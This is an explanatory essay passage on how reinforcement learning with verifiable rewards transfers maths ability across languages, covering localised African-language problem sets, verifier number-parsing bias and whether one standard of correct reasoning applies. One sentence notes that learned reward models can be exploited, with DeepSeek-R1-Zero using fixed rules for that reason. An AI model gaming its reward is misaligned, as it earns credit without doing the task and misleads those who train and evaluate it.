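Azime and colleagues replaced the names, organisations and currencies in AfriMGSM, a set of maths problems in African languages. About 86% of the problems contain at least one of these. In one Swahili problem, Mandy owes Benedict 100 dollars, and in the new version Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by as much as 9 points, and most of the other models also did worse.

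When the team put the same African names and currencies into the English problems, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B did better than on the originals, while Aya Expanse 32B did worse. In all these tests the models had to answer without showing any working, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

Training on local settings made only a small difference. When Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on ordinary Swahili translations, it scored 2.0 points lower on the localised test than on the translated one, and when they fine-tuned it on localised problems, it scored 1.2 points higher. On a test of 250 problems, those gaps are five questions and three questions.

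Changing names and currencies is also a shallow form of adaptation. If the numbers stay the same, a debt of 100 dollars becomes a debt of 100 shillings, which is less than one dollar in Kenya. Azime and colleagues call for problems built around what people in a community actually do. Language models may not write such problems reliably. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), an audit of word problems that models adapted to other cultures, cites earlier research in which models added references to alcohol when writing for Arab settings. It also notes that the cultural setting strongly affects how students engage with a problem, which is a reason to adapt problems even if the models' scores don't change.

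The American settings probably explain little of the gap between languages. The largest average drop in these English tests was 13 points, in a small model, while Huang and colleagues' Qwen model ended 76 points lower in Swahili than in English. None of the three teams used reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their results whether training on local problems would improve transfer.

### The case for the reward

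There is still a good case for rewarding correct answers. Every language gained in the three runs in the table of gaps, Thai by as much as 64 points, even though the training problems were all in English or German. In Yang and colleagues' matched comparison, GRPO on English problems raised accuracy in low-resource languages, while SFT on the same problems lowered it.

Much of the unevenness also existed before the reward was applied. A model with little Swahili in its pretraining data will misread Swahili questions even if the verifier scores its answers fairly. Kang and colleagues traced most of Qwen3-4B's Swahili gap on school problems to misreading.

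Other rewards could easily be less neutral. A learned reward model has to judge text in every language, and it could be less accurate in the languages it was trained on least. It could also be easier to exploit, which is why DeepSeek used only fixed rules to reward reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Tülu 3*, adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's reward gave noisier results and lower GSM8K accuracy.

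The gap has also nearly closed in the strongest models, at least on easy problems, as the corrected MGSM scores showed.

These are good reasons to use the reward, but they don't make it neutral. Performance can improve in every language while the gap between languages widens, as happened in SmolLM3. Pretraining can explain why a model misreads Swahili. But when a verifier parses "2.000" as 2, the fault is in the reward itself, and more French text in pretraining would not fix it.

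Pretraining and the reward both contribute to the drift into English. Developers can limit this drift without changing the pretraining. Park and colleagues kept their model reasoning in Ukrainian by adding a reward for Ukrainian words, though this lowered its accuracy somewhat.

The leading models' near-equal scores don't show that their rewards were neutral either. Their developers use many kinds of training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of RLVR. MGSM also leaves out languages such as Twi, where Xu and colleagues found large gaps even on school problems.

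### A shared standard of correct reasoning

Uneven transfer isn't a reason to reject a single standard of correct mathematics for all languages. Comparing a model's 85.8% accuracy in English with its 9.5% in Swahili makes sense only if the same answers are right in both. Kang and colleagues' result also suggests that the model has trouble understanding Swahili, since it can usually solve the problem once it has the English meaning.

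Evidence against a shared standard would be a faithfully translated problem that competent speakers of two languages answer differently without either making a reasoning mistake. The nearest cases involve conventions, such as whether 05/12 is a date in May or December, and these questions have one answer once they state the convention.

It is less clear that the reward is neutral between methods. Karim and colleagues suggest that people in different cultures may prefer different ways of organising a problem, and that models learn the ways most common in their training data. The verifier accepts any method that produces the right number, but GRPO can reinforce only the methods a model tries, and these may come mostly from English text. The studies of cultural settings compared only final answers, so they can't show whether training makes models' methods more alike.

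The verifier also checks only the answer, not the reasoning. A model can earn the full reward after misreading a word that doesn't affect the number, as in the Japanese question where dahlias became daisies. Improving how the verifier reads numbers would not change this. Someone would also have to check the reasoning, in a language they can read.
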